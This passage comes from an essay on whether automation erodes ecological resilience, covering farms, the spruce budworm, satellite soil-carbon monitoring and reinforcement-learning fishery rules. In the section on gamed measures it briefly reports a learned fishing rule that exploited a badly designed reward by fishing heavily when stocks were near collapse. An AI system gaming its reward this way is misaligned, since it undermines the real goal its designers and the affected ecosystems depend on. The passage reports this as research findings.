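Galaz and colleagues accept that greater efficiency may be desirable in engineered systems such as energy and traffic, but they think living systems are different. Managing a landscape to produce a small set of goods often undermines its long-term resilience and makes it more prone to abrupt and sometimes irreversible change. Industrial farmland produces high yields of a few crops, but it has lost much of the biodiversity that breaks down organic matter, controls pests and pollinates plants. With fewer species, it is more vulnerable to drought and new pests.

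Biggs and colleagues explain why the loss could go unnoticed. In Ugandan forests, mammals from mice to chimpanzees spread tree seeds. A local disturbance harms the small mammals, but the larger ones can move around and keep spreading seeds. In a good year the forest might manage with fewer of these species, and someone trying to make it more efficient could reasonably mistake the extra ones for waste, because their value appears only when something goes wrong.

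However, Biggs and colleagues argue in the same paper that a system can have too much diversity and redundancy as well as too little, so a gain in efficiency does not necessarily reduce resilience. Overlapping organisations, for example, can raise costs, fight over power and issue contradictory rules, until the system struggles to adapt. They expect resilience to be highest at intermediate levels of diversity and redundancy, but say that the exact relationship is unknown. A program that simplifies an overcomplicated fishery agency might therefore improve its resilience. Most industrial farms probably have too little diversity already, so losing resilience to efficiency is a greater concern for them.

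The claim that automation itself is reducing resilience has much weaker support. Galaz and colleagues based their paper on two workshops and on literature from fields rarely studied together, and they did not attempt a systematic review. They leave the question of whether AI further simplifies farms and forests to future research, and they expect it to be hard to answer because many forces other than technology change how people use land.

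Schön and colleagues go a little further and describe a "systemic erosion of resilience", in which optimising for short-term efficiency removes the diversity and redundancy that protect a system. They conducted a narrative review, for which one person selected the literature, and six interviews, two for each of three industries. These methods can't establish how often such erosion happens. They present the interviews as illustrations and acknowledge that large-scale disruption of ecosystems by AI remains unquantified.

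Pérez-Ortiz comes closest to offering a test of this view. The paper proposes that AI systems optimised for narrow goals are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it in complex, contested areas such as climate policy and conservation. Short-term improvements may then coincide with falling resilience. Pérez-Ortiz calls the claim falsifiable and suggests comparing conventional systems with systems designed on planet-centred principles. No one has yet run that comparison, and it would mainly test whether planet-centred design helps. Even if the planet-centred systems did better, the conventional ones might still be doing more good than harm. Testing the original claim would also require comparing farms or fisheries that adopt AI with similar ones that don't, and measuring the resilience of both groups before and after the adoption.

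These works also depend on one another. Schön and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the conflict between efficiency and resilience, and Pérez-Ortiz cites both. Victor Galaz, the political scientist who led the 2021 paper, has since made a broader case in *Dark Machines* (Galaz, 2025), which covers automation, finance, misinformation and other topics. In its summary of the book, *New book* (2025), the Beijer Institute, where Galaz works, says society must either let AI speed up the loss of resilience or act forcefully to redirect it. The agreement among these authors shows that the concern has spread, but it should count as one line of argument, not four separate findings.

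Galaz does not oppose AI in general. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a report partly funded by Google DeepMind, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) see vast potential for AI in sustainability research but warn about biased data and rebound effects.

There may be few rules that would make anyone check whether resilience is falling. Galaz and colleagues counted keywords in 186 published sets of principles for responsible or ethical AI and found that words related to sustainability appeared much less often than words for social concerns such as fairness and privacy. They call this a "rough and imperfect metric", and a keyword count can't show whether companies follow the principles they publish. Pérez-Ortiz cites other analyses with similar findings, in which only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly addressed non-human life, the environment or ecological systems.

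### The shock, and the part played by speed

The last step rests on ecological theory and on cases that don't involve AI. Biggs and colleagues write that an abrupt shift usually results from a shock combined with gradual change in a slow variable. For example, a lake collects nutrients for years, and then a large rainstorm turns it murky. *Below the Surface* (2026) applies the fast-slow mathematics of such shifts to the resilience of science as an institution. The theory explains how a shock could expose a hidden loss, but whether an automated farm has such a loss depends on step 4, which none of these works demonstrates.

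They also do little to show that speed is responsible. The argument about brittleness applies equally to a plantation whose manager makes one decision a year, if the manager cares only about timber. Galaz's earlier work on trading, summarised in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast* (2017), does treat speed itself as a danger, but soil can't fail in seconds as markets can. For farms, forests and fisheries, the best case against speed is still the indirect one, that rapid feedback draws attention and money towards whatever responds quickly.

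### What managing slow variables would require

Biggs and colleagues recommend managing slow variables and feedbacks. This is the third of their seven principles for keeping ecosystems useful to people. They chose the principles through a literature review, a workshop run as a mock court and a survey of leading experts. They wrote them for policy and management in general, so applying this one to an automated system takes some interpretation.

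The slow variable obviously has to be measured, but judging by the toy farm, the measurements needn't be frequent or very precise. Under the loop, the soil takes about 20 years to lose 0.01 from its starting value of 0.78. If a soil test can reliably detect that loss, cutting the yield target by slightly less than 2 per cent at that point would be enough to stop the decline. A test that can detect only a loss of 0.05 would still give a warning 72 years before the harvest falls.

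Measuring the soil is useless if the program is still set to keep yield at 0.90 regardless of the soil's condition. The yield target must fall when the soil declines, and someone must have the authority to lower it. Biggs and colleagues say that monitoring alone is insufficient. Scientists have identified several key slow variables in the climate, for example, but competing interests and disagreement have delayed a coordinated international response.

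Managing feedbacks is harder, because it can mean letting the fast variable get worse. Biggs and colleagues warn against interventions that hide or remove the feedbacks that keep a system stable. They mention the argument that engineering works in the Mississippi delta contributed to the 2005 flood in New Orleans by preventing natural movements of sediment and floodwater from absorbing changes in flow. On the toy farm, the equivalent protection is a limit on compensation. If the owner caps input at 0.15, a quarter above its starting level, the harvest starts to slip after about 46 years, which reveals the problem much sooner than under the original ceiling. The harvest eventually settles near 0.85 instead of 0.60.

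Pérez-Ortiz would also keep a system in use only if its operators watch how the environment and people respond, compare the results with what would happen without AI, and decide in advance what would make them modify or withdraw it. A farmer could do part of this by running one field the old way and comparing the soils. But switching off a program doesn't restore what has been lost. Biggs and colleagues give the example of grassland that trees have invaded because people suppressed fires. Bringing fire back is often not enough, since large trees survive it and stop it spreading, so people may have to remove the trees. A trigger for withdrawing a farm program should therefore depend on the soil or the input, because once the yield falls it is too late for an easy recovery.

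Some precautions only work across many farms. Biggs and colleagues note that close connections can synchronise behaviour, as when news of a higher timber price spreads quickly and many people cut trees at once. If the farms in a region used different programs, or at least different settings, they would be less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

All of this assumes people know which slow variables matter. Biggs and colleagues admit that practical experience of identifying and managing them is limited outside a few well-studied cases such as lakes. As a substitute, they suggest protecting the natural processes that regulate an ecosystem, including erosion control and nutrient cycling. They also hoped early-warning statistics would make monitoring easier, but later tests on lake plankton were discouraging. Cost is another obstacle, because a buyer who expects a machine to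 pay for itself in two years has little reason to pay for soil tests that may show nothing useful for twenty.

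## The view that targets and incentives do the damage, not speed

A rival account blames the targets people set and the incentives behind them. On this view, a fast machine does roughly what a slow agency would have done with the same instructions. A buyer who wants a machine to pay for itself in two years had just as little reason to look after the soil before the machine existed. People ran down forests, pastures and fisheries long before computers existed, usually by controlling one quantity and ignoring whatever supported it.

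Early scientific forestry in Germany is an example. Foresters planted a single species of conifer to produce timber, and many of the animals that had lived in the old forest disappeared. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, quotes the political scientist James Scott on how the foresters compensated for this by hand. They put up boxes for the owls and woodpeckers that had nested in hollow trees, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren tended, but they went on planting one species.

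### How successful control weakens a system

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, described a pattern behind many such failures. At first, an agency succeeds in controlling an erratic natural quantity. But control reduces the system's natural variation, which makes the system less resilient. Meanwhile, businesses invest as if the good years will continue, until they depend on the control and demand more of it. The agency, encouraged by its success, drops research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling the target more efficiently. By the time a shock comes, its staff no longer know the system well and find it hard to change their approach.

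Holling (1996) explains in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* how cattle ranching made dry grasslands in eastern and southern Africa less resilient. Wild herds had grazed the land intensely for a time and then let it recover. This kept a balance between productive grasses that were vulnerable to drought and deep-rooted grasses that could survive both drought and heavy grazing. Ranchers replaced the wild herds with a steady, moderate number of cattle. Without the bouts of intense grazing, the productive grasses crowded out the deep-rooted ones. The land produced more for a while, but the grassland could no longer withstand drought, and woody shrubs could suddenly take over.

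The ranchers varied the grazing less than the wild herds had, so rapid adjustment can't explain the harm. Holling blames the constancy itself.

Holling and colleagues open *Panarchy* with this example and several others. Pest control leaves the host plants lusher, which gives the surviving pests better conditions. Good catches attract investment in fishing, which makes it harder to cut back when the stock declines, as happened before Canada's northern cod collapsed. Flood control encourages people to settle in fertile valleys, so a flood that overwhelms the dikes does much more damage. In the flood case, the slow variable, the number of people and buildings at risk, rises instead of falling. The river managers may see nothing wrong because the water stays at the level they want.

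The same chapter gives a more political explanation, in which powerful minorities win subsidies that make it profitable to deplete a resource. In that case, managers may understand the slow variable well but lack the power to protect it.

These examples are all failures, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Holling and colleagues noticed this problem and asked why exploited resources have not collapsed everywhere if success so often undermines itself. Cox mentions the counter-argument that pursuing a single goal can also protect whatever that goal depends on. Much of the US Endangered Species Act works this way, because managers who want to save one species have to look after its habitat.

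Holling also considered a case in which tight control succeeds. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them. They can survive internal temperatures across a range of only about 20°C, compared with about 40°C for land animals that do not regulate their temperature. Yet birds and mammals have flourished. Holling attributes this partly to five overlapping mechanisms, including evaporative cooling and metabolic heat, which are not very efficient individually but respond continually to changes in the body. An agency with one target and one instrument has no such backup. Designers could presumably build an automated controller with either a single mechanism or several overlapping ones.

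### The spruce budworm

Ecologists have worked out this account in most detail for the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of fir and spruce in eastern North America. In New Brunswick, outbreaks come every 30 to 45 years. Clark, Jones and Holling (1979) report in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* that the insect can become a thousand times more common within three or four years. The outbreak then spreads over thousands of square kilometres and collapses after 7 to 16 years, often having killed much of the forest.

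Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, explained this cycle as a fast insect living on a slow forest. A balsam fir needs 7 to 10 years to replace its foliage and can live for 100 to 150 years. Their equation for the insect is

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

B is the number of larvae per acre and r is their growth rate. The first term describes growth up to K, the number the foliage can feed. The second is the number that birds eat. Birds mostly eat other things when larvae are rare, and hunt larvae more actively as they become common. Eventually the birds are full, and the number they eat levels off at β. The larval density at which this starts depends on α.

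The equation represents the forest through K and α, which both rise in proportion to branch area. A growing forest feeds more larvae and gives the birds more foliage to search, so the birds gradually lose control of the larvae. The table gives solutions of the equation, in larvae per average branch, using the paper's field estimates.

| Branch area, as a share of a mature forest | Level at which birds hold the budworm | Level above which an outbreak starts |
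|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| 40 per cent | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 49 per cent | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 51 per cent or more | none | any |

Above the outbreak level, numbers climb to about 330 larvae per branch, where food runs short. *Fast and slow advances toward a deeper integration of theory and empiricism* (Abbott, Ji and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an outbreak can start. A random surge, such as an influx of moths, can push the insect over the level in the last column. The forest can also grow until the lower resting point disappears, here at about half its mature branch area, and then no surge is needed. In the decades before that, the budworm stays rare and larval counts change little.

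The model also has strong hysteresis. An outbreak starts at half the mature branch area, but if nothing else changed, the branches would have to shrink to about 1 per cent of that area before birds could control the insects again. The insects cause the forest to collapse, and a new forest starts the cycle again. Abbott and colleagues point out that in most studies of such shifts an outside force changes the slow variable, whereas here the insects themselves change the forest.

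### What insecticide did to the cycle

By the early 1950s New Brunswick's forest had matured and an outbreak had begun. Managers sprayed insecticide from aircraft, which delayed the death of the trees and saved the pulp and paper industry in the short term. Companies responded by building more mills.

Spraying also replaced the cycle of boom and collapse with what Ludwig and colleagues call a "perpetual outbreak". Based on the field estimates and their equation for the trees' energy reserves, the trees can survive with fewer than about 120 larvae per branch. Spraying could therefore keep the forest green while leaving over a hundred times as many insects as in a quiet year.

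Clark and colleagues argued that this state was unstable because only repeated spraying maintained it. If the insects became resistant, or a court restricted the doses, a large area of mature forest would be exposed at once. Their more detailed simulation divided about 4.5 million hectares into 265 blocks. With the historical rules for spraying and logging, the simulation reproduced the main pattern of 1953 to 1975, a moderate infestation that persisted while the forest slowly deteriorated.

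The officials in charge misjudged how much wood they had. One of their main goals at the start of the project was to reduce the stock of standing timber to a more economical level, but the analysis showed that the stock was already badly depleted. Holling describes complacent agency staff who believed that they were controlling the damage cheaply and had plenty of wood. But higher oil prices and public pressure over pesticides were making spraying more expensive, while logging and years of moderate defoliation were reducing the number of harvestable trees. In the late 1970s a forest inventory finally showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills. The province then passed a law that changed its logging licences and forest management.

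### Where later evidence disputes the model

Entomologists still disagree about what causes budworm outbreaks. *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm (Lepidoptera: Tortricidae) Population Ecology* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) reviews three explanations. The oldest, from the 1920s, is that forestry caused outbreaks by favouring the trees budworm prefers. The second is the idea behind the model, that a budworm population can settle at either a low or a high level. In the 1980s, a new analysis of data from New Brunswick's 1940s outbreak challenged that idea and led to the third explanation, that budworm numbers follow a long cycle driven mainly by natural enemies. If the third explanation is right, an outbreak can begin without the forest crossing a threshold.

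More recent research has supported parts of all three. It also suggests that very sparse populations struggle because moths can't find mates, a difficulty the equation leaves out, and that moths arriving from elsewhere can overcome this. *A model of an Outbreak*, a set of lecture notes, adds that the model ignores parasites and disease, and calls its biological basis "not very solid". The notes also say that the outbreaks of about 1910, 1940 and 1970 stripped 10, 25 and 55 million hectares. The account of spraying would predict that the last outbreak was the largest, but the area had already more than doubled between the first two outbreaks, before spraying began.

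The agreement between the equations and the simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ludwig and colleagues took many of their best estimates from the simulation, and both models relied heavily on the same field study.

The claim that spraying turned a cycle into a permanent outbreak is uncertain, because it depends on the disputed question of what drives the insect. But whatever the cause of the outbreaks, mills expanded while the supply of wood shrank, and officials learned of this late. An argument about targets and incentives rests mostly on these facts.

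### Whether speed is necessary

In the New Brunswick agencies, people made the decisions on a timescale of about a year. If the agencies produced the pattern that worries critics of automation, machine speed is not necessary for it. The toy farm supports the same conclusion, since a loop that adjusted its input once a year ruined the soil almost as soon as one that adjusted it every second.

The case rules out the claim that the trouble begins only when machines decide faster than people can, but it does not show that speed mismatch is harmless. The mismatch existed without computers, because yearly spraying is fast compared with a tree that takes 80 years to mature. Technology also mattered, since aircraft and new pesticides let managers treat far more forest than they otherwise could have.

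Defenders of the speed argument can reply that a cause can make an outcome worse without being necessary for it. People drowned in floods before anyone paved over wetlands, but paving can still make floods worse. Automation could likewise speed up a decline through the four routes in the toy model, spread the same mistake across a region, or make the damage harder to undo because nobody remembers how to run the system by hand. The logic is sound, but the old cases can't provide the evidence this reply needs.

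The most useful evidence would separate the effects of automation from those of the target. Suppose researchers followed four groups of similar farms, two run by people and two by automated systems. One group of each kind would aim only for yield, and the other would also have to maintain its soil. If soil declined at the same rate on both groups of yield-only farms, the target would be causing the damage. If it declined faster on the automated ones, automation would be adding to the damage, and records of total input could show whether greater throughput was the cause. To see whether the damage spreads more widely, researchers could check whether the same mistakes occur in the same season on farms that use the same software. Reversibility would take longer to test, because researchers would have to restore the soil on both human-run and automated farms and compare the time and cost.

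### Changing prices, property rights, quotas and targets

If targets and incentives do the damage, the remedy is to change them, whether people or programs make the decisions. A government could end subsidies for depleting a resource, charge for damaging inputs, or give users rights that are worth more when the resource is healthy. A charge on fertiliser could lead the toy farm's owner to set a slightly lower yield target, which the program would pursue as reliably as the old one.

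Perrings's (1999) *Comment on "Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management"* supports part of this reasoning. Perrings discusses models of shallow lakes polluted by phosphates. The three main variants assume different political or property rights arrangements. He concludes that how a lake changes depends partly on those rules and on how much people value the future. The same lake could therefore change differently under different rules, even with the same equipment around it.

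Supporters of this view disagree about which rules would help. Holling and Meffe reject further command-and-control regulation and favour incentives. They propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. A fixed quota can break this rule by letting a fleet land the same tonnage every year, so that the catch stays steady and the fish stock absorbs all the variation. A quota set as a share of the measured stock falls when the stock does.

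Cox doubts that private ownership or local control is enough. A timber company can simplify a forest as thoroughly as a government can, and communities that manage their own resources sometimes treat symptoms too. Cox also warns that experts can promote tradable fishing quotas as a simple answer for every fishery, which repeats the original mistake.

It may also be hard to get agreement to the change. Businesses that have grown because control succeeded tend to ask for more of it, and New Brunswick passed the new law only after the inventory had shown that the mills would run short of wood.

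## The view that algorithms make slow variables easier to track

New Brunswick's officials had sprayed the forest for about 25 years before an inventory showed how little timber was left. Optimists about automation see cases like this as failures of measurement. People are bad at noticing slow change, lose old records and tend to compare this year with last year. A computer can keep every reading for decades at almost no cost and respond to changes too small for anyone to see. These optimists therefore see neglected slow variables as a reason for more automation, provided that someone includes them in the program.

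On the toy farm, this takes one extra instruction. Suppose the program measures the soil each year and sets the yield target 0.01 below the level at which the soil would start to decline, up to a maximum of 0.90. It does this without needing a committee's decision. The first target is 0.88. The soil then slowly improves, and after about a century it can support a yield of 0.90 permanently. The owner gives up about 2 per cent of the harvest at first.

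This only works if the program measures the soil accurately. If its readings are too high by more than 0.02, the soil still declines. The owner could allow for errors by setting a lower target, but would then give up more of the harvest.

### Soil carbon from space

Researchers usually track organic matter by measuring the carbon in it. Soil with more carbon tends to be darker, so satellite images can indicate carbon levels when a field lies bare between crops. Researchers match the images with laboratory tests and train a model to estimate carbon elsewhere.

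Models can map soil carbon very accurately. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Monitoring and Trend Analysis of Surface Soil Organic Carbon*, mapped it across a river basin in northeast China with an R² of 0.91, meaning that their model accounted for 91% of the variation between samples. But a model that can show which fields have more carbon may still be poor at showing whether a field is losing it, because carbon differs far more between fields than it changes within one field in a decade.

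Scientists in Bavaria have sampled the same 100 sites seven times since 1986, which provides a rare chance to test this. In *Spatiotemporal Monitoring of Cropland Soil Organic Carbon Changes From Space*, Broeg, Don and colleagues (2024) compared satellite estimates with soil records from these and other sites. R² was 0.61 for the amount of carbon but only 0.16 for the long-term trends. The estimates showed a clear rise where the soil records showed a clear fall, or the reverse, at only 5 per cent of the sites.

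The typical change in soil carbon took at least 25 years to exceed the error in the estimates. At another 331 sites, sampled twice ten years apart, the predicted and measured changes showed no significant relationship. Where soil had less than 15 grams of carbon per kilogram, even 35 years was too short. A warning may matter most in those poorer soils. An update, *Quantifying the uncertainty of remote sensing-based soil carbon monitoring* (Broeg, Erasmi and Don, 2026), still found that most cases needed 25 years or more.

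Results from Wallonia, in southern Belgium, are more discouraging for individual farmers. In *Multispectral bare soil composites as a resource for SOC mapping*, De Bièvre, Defourny and van Wesemael (2026) used satellite images to map soil carbon, with a typical error of 2.7 grams per kilogram for a single field. They calculated that two such maps could reliably show a change in one field only if it reached 12.4 grams per kilogram. The average field has about 13, so it would have to lose nearly all its carbon before the maps could reliably show the loss. Better farming might add about 1 gram per kilogram in 10 to 15 years. They concluded that these images are unsuitable for monitoring single fields over periods shorter than 50 years.

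An error of that size is about a fifth of the average field's carbon, which corresponds to 0.16 on the toy farm's soil scale. To be safe against readings that much too high, the owner would have to start with a target of about 0.81, and would give up a tenth of the harvest whenever the readings were right.

Averaging over many fields reduces random error. For whole soil regions in Wallonia, the standard error of the average was between 0.004 and 0.138 grams. *Modeling soil organic carbon changes using signal-to-noise analysis* found the same pattern in European survey data, where estimates of change were unreliable at single sites but improved when researchers pooled data over larger areas. Averaging can't remove an error that affects every field at once, such as a wet spring that darkens the soil. Even so, satellite estimates may give a regional government a useful warning but be of little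 help to the farmer who sets the fertiliser dose.

Claims of faster detection need scrutiny. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite remote sensing enables monitoring of soil organic carbon decline in croplands*, report a 5.14 per cent fall in soil carbon across the Chinese province of Jilin in seven years. That figure is the fall in a ratio of two infrared bands, which they chose because it tracked carbon at 34 sample sites. Soil samples also showed an overall decline, so the direction is probably right. But at several sites the ratio rose while the measured carbon fell, and the percentage fall in carbon may differ from that in the ratio.

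### Soil samples and input records

Soil samples taken by hand have a similar problem. The smallest difference that they can reliably detect is

D = (σ/√n)(t₁ + t₂)

Here σ is the variation in carbon across the field and n is the number of samples. The two t values depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed change the researcher accepts, and they usually add up to between 3 and 4. Halving D takes about four times as many samples.

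*Soil organic carbon assessment in perennial agriculture* applied this formula to a test site in Sweden. With ten samples, researchers would need 3 years to confirm a very rapid gain in carbon, 15 years for a moderate one and 51 years for a slow one. Detecting a difference of 1 gram per kilogram would take about 93 samples.

The toy farm's soil loses about 6 per cent of its quality in 63 years. If that loss were in carbon, and the field were an average Walloon one as uneven as the Swedish site, the owner would need roughly 130 samples to detect it. This is feasible, but far more than a routine soil test involves. *Carbon Farming* (2026) cites World Bank guidance that remote sensing has made monitoring cheaper per hectare, but verifying a change in carbon still requires significant spending on ground data.

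The program's input records are a cheaper source of warning, since on the toy farm the input rises long before the harvest falls. On a real farm, weather and changes of crop would make this signal less clear, but the owner could still use it to decide when to pay for a proper soil survey.

### Vessels, closures and fish stocks

Satellites are better at finding fishing boats than at counting fish. Their radar can detect a large vessel through cloud and at night, even if the crew has switched off the device that broadcasts its position. This gives managers a better idea of how much fishing takes place, and they can see a rise in the number of boats within a season. But boat numbers measure the pressure on fish stocks, and the stocks themselves may take years to respond. Related technology also helps crews find fish, which can raise catches.

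In dynamic ocean management, managers change rules or move closed areas as sea conditions change. They might close a patch of water for a few days because its temperature suggests that turtles are passing through. Fast decisions help here because the animals move quickly. *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) cites earlier modelling in which adjusting reserve boundaries substantially improved economic outcomes. But a daily map of where turtles are likely to be doesn't show whether there are fewer turtles than twenty years ago.

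How long a record managers need for a fish stock depends partly on how erratically the fish breed. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, modelled walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. In their model, the fish have a 2.5 per cent chance each year of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. Such a year comes once in 40 years on average, but more than a third of 40-year records would contain none. A stock could therefore dwindle for decades between good years, and a manager would struggle to tell this decline from one caused by overfishing.

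### Fishing rules and the discount rate

Once managers have an estimate of the stock, they can easily include it in a decision rule. In the standard model, a stock X grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K)

where r is its maximum growth rate and K is the largest stock the environment can support. Growth is greatest when the stock is at K/2. With r at 0.4 and K at 10, a stock of 5 grows by 1 a year, which is the largest catch that can continue indefinitely.

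A constant-escapement rule sets how many fish must escape the nets. If the target is 5, the fleet takes 2 when the stock is 7 and nothing when it is 4. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses an earlier proof that a rule of this kind is optimal under certain conditions.

A program that maximises only the current period's profit behaves very differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated such an agent in a fishery with the growth figures above. At the simulation's prices and costs, profit keeps rising until the catch reaches 10, the size of the entire unfished stock, so the agent always took as much as it could. The stock was gone in about 15 steps, whereas a crude rule of taking 0.5 at each step kept the fishery going.

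The survey compared these with a plan that also counted future profits, using a discount factor of 0.95. This means that a unit of profit next year is worth 0.95 of a unit now. A simpler calculation, with a fixed price and no fishing costs, shows the effect of this number. One extra fish left in the sea becomes 1 + r(1 − 2X/K) fish next year. With γ (gamma) as the discount factor, the best stock to leave is the one at which

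γ[1 + r(1 − 2X/K)] = 1

If the left side is below 1 even for a tiny stock, the most profitable plan is to catch every fish now. The table gives the results for K = 10.

| Discount factor per year | Stock left, r = 0.4 | Lasting yearly catch, r = 0.4 | Stock left, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no discounting) | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 3.6 | 0.92 | 0 |
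| 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the fast-growing stock is nearly as safe as without discounting, but the slow-growing one disappears because money invested at the corresponding interest rate, about 5 per cent, grows faster than the fish. In practice, the last fish may cost too much to catch, which gives some protection. But a program with perfect data on the slow stock would still fish it out if its owner chose an objective with this discount factor, so better measurement isn't enough to protect the stock.

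Engineers may also choose the discount factor, γ, for technical reasons. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) note in *Pretty darn good control* that it helps training find strategies that yield rewards within roughly 1/ln(1/γ) steps. A factor of 0.99 gives about 100 steps, which is a century for a program that decides once a year but only about four days for one that decides every hour. The hourly program would need a factor of about 0.999999 to cover a century.

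Decision speed could therefore matter in a way the toy farm doesn't show. Engineers who speed up a learning system without changing the factor per step also make it more short-sighted. This is an inference from the formula, and adjusting the factor avoids the problem.

### What learned fishing rules can add

The 2023 study tested whether reinforcement learning could manage a fishery better than standard rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. The reward was the total catch over up to 200 years, with a penalty if any species came close to extinction. The researchers compared the learned rule with constant escapement and with constant mortality, which takes the same share of the stock every year. They tuned both standard rules by trying many settings.

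With a single species, the program rediscovered constant escapement. When the fleet caught only one of three species, every approach did about equally well. When it caught two competing species that shared a predator, the learned rule earned more on average than the other approaches and led to fewer near-extinctions, largely because it cut fishing when the predator became scarce. The learned rule also did better in a fourth model, where the growth rate of one species fell by half over a century.

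However, the study assumed that managers could measure all three species perfectly and that every boat would obey. The walleye study more realistically assumed typical survey errors of 10 per cent. It compared five rules over 1,000 simulated years against three goals: the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a large catch of fish older than ten years for trophy fishing. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a column.

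| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with tuned settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network using stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network using stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, the differences between rules were small compared with the variation between simulations, and a simple rule with well-chosen settings did as well as a neural network. For trophy fishing, the network with data on average weight did about 30 per cent better than the next-best rule. The weight data helped it distinguish many young fish from a few old ones, so it could wait roughly 8 to 15 years after an exceptional breeding year before fishing heavily.

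All these rules acted once a year. The results support the optimists' claim that a program can make good use of slow information, but the gains came from better information and better-chosen settings rather than faster decisions.

### When looking ahead prevents overshoot

Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, modelled many people sharing an environment, rather than one manager controlling a whole fishery. Each person chooses between a low-impact and a high-impact way of using the environment. Short-sighted people switch to whichever has the higher payoff now. The environment responds slowly, so by the time the payoffs change, too many people have made the same choice, and the system swings back and forth.

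Forecasters in the model assume that the environment will keep changing at its present rate. They judge the advantage of the low-impact choice by

A + (1/r)(dn/dt)(dA/dn)

A is its advantage today, n is the state of the environment and r is now the discount rate, so a low r means people care more about the future. The formula adds the effect of the current trend to today's payoff. When everyone forecasts and r is low enough, the swings stop. Even a minority of forecasters can help a great deal. In one example, they made up only about 15 per cent of the population in the long run, yet the swings shrank and everyone's average payoff rose.

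Forecasting fails to spread when people discount the future heavily, because forecasters then act much like people who don't forecast but still pay for the forecasts. It can also fail if too few people start doing it. Even when it spreads, not everyone adopts it, because a stable environment leaves little to forecast and people who don't forecast avoid the cost. Cheap computing should help forecasting spread by lowering that cost.

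Tilman and colleagues also found that forecasting doesn't solve the tragedy of the commons, in which people damage a shared resource because each gains from using more of it. Forecasting removed most of the extra loss caused by the swings, but average payoffs remained below what people could have achieved by agreeing on how many should choose each option.

The model also assumes that forecasters know the exact trend, which nobody does for soil carbon in a single field. With a discount rate of 0.05, the formula multiplies the trend, and any error in it, by 20. A patient forecaster with ten years of noisy soil data might therefore react strongly to a trend that isn't there. Projecting the current trend forward would also give no warning of a threshold that the system hasn't reached.

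### Gamed measures, changing ecosystems and missing authority

Once money depends on a measurement, people have a reason to improve the measured value without improving what it represents. If a scheme paid farmers for soil carbon estimated from space, a farmer might raise the estimate without adding carbon, because moisture and crop residues also change how soil reflects light. De Bièvre and colleagues warn that one of their most useful satellite indices may be linked to carbon only indirectly and so may not track changes over time.

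Programs can also exploit a badly designed reward. In the single-species fishery, the learned rule fished heavily at some very low stock levels. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think the program learned this early in training, when extinction was already close and a last big catch earned more than restraint.

Defenders can reply that random soil tests would catch much of the cheating, and that two unrelated measures are harder to fake than one. Broeg and colleagues also raise the possibility of using satellites to check the soil improvements that carbon-farming schemes claim.

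Another objection is that a model trained on the past may fail when an ecosystem changes. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* warns of this in AI systems built on historical ecological conditions. The fishery with the falling growth rate only partly answers the objection, because the program had trained on that same decline. When the researchers altered other features of the ecosystem, they retrained the program for each version, so they did not test how an existing rule performs in an unfamiliar ecosystem. They suggest training on many different models instead. People who manage fisheries also rely on past data, so a fair test would compare them with the program under the same unexpected change.

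The objection about authority is harder to answer with better technology. Constant escapement is uncommon outside salmon fisheries because it means closing the fishery whenever the stock is below its target. The law can also narrow the choice of rules. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues say that analysts typically consider only rules based on the stock's total weight, as legislation requires, even where the age of the fish might matter.

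Optimists can reply that an automatic rule settles the question of authority in advance. If a government adopts the rule while fish are plentiful, the survey results determine any catch cuts, and nobody has to argue for them again in a bad year. Fishers may well accept the rule more readily when they don't expect it to close the fishery soon. But the government can usually suspend the rule, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when the stock is low.

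## Evidence from markets that trade faster than people can react

Fishery managers have months to decide whether to overrule a program, but stock traders may have less than a second. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) mention a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds, and point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. In that time the chip could prepare almost 880,000 trades, one after another. If speed by itself does harm, the harm should be easiest to see in markets like these.

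### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down almost 9 per cent for the day. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, put the steepest part of the fall at 900 points in less than five minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length from the two US market regulators' joint report on their investigation.

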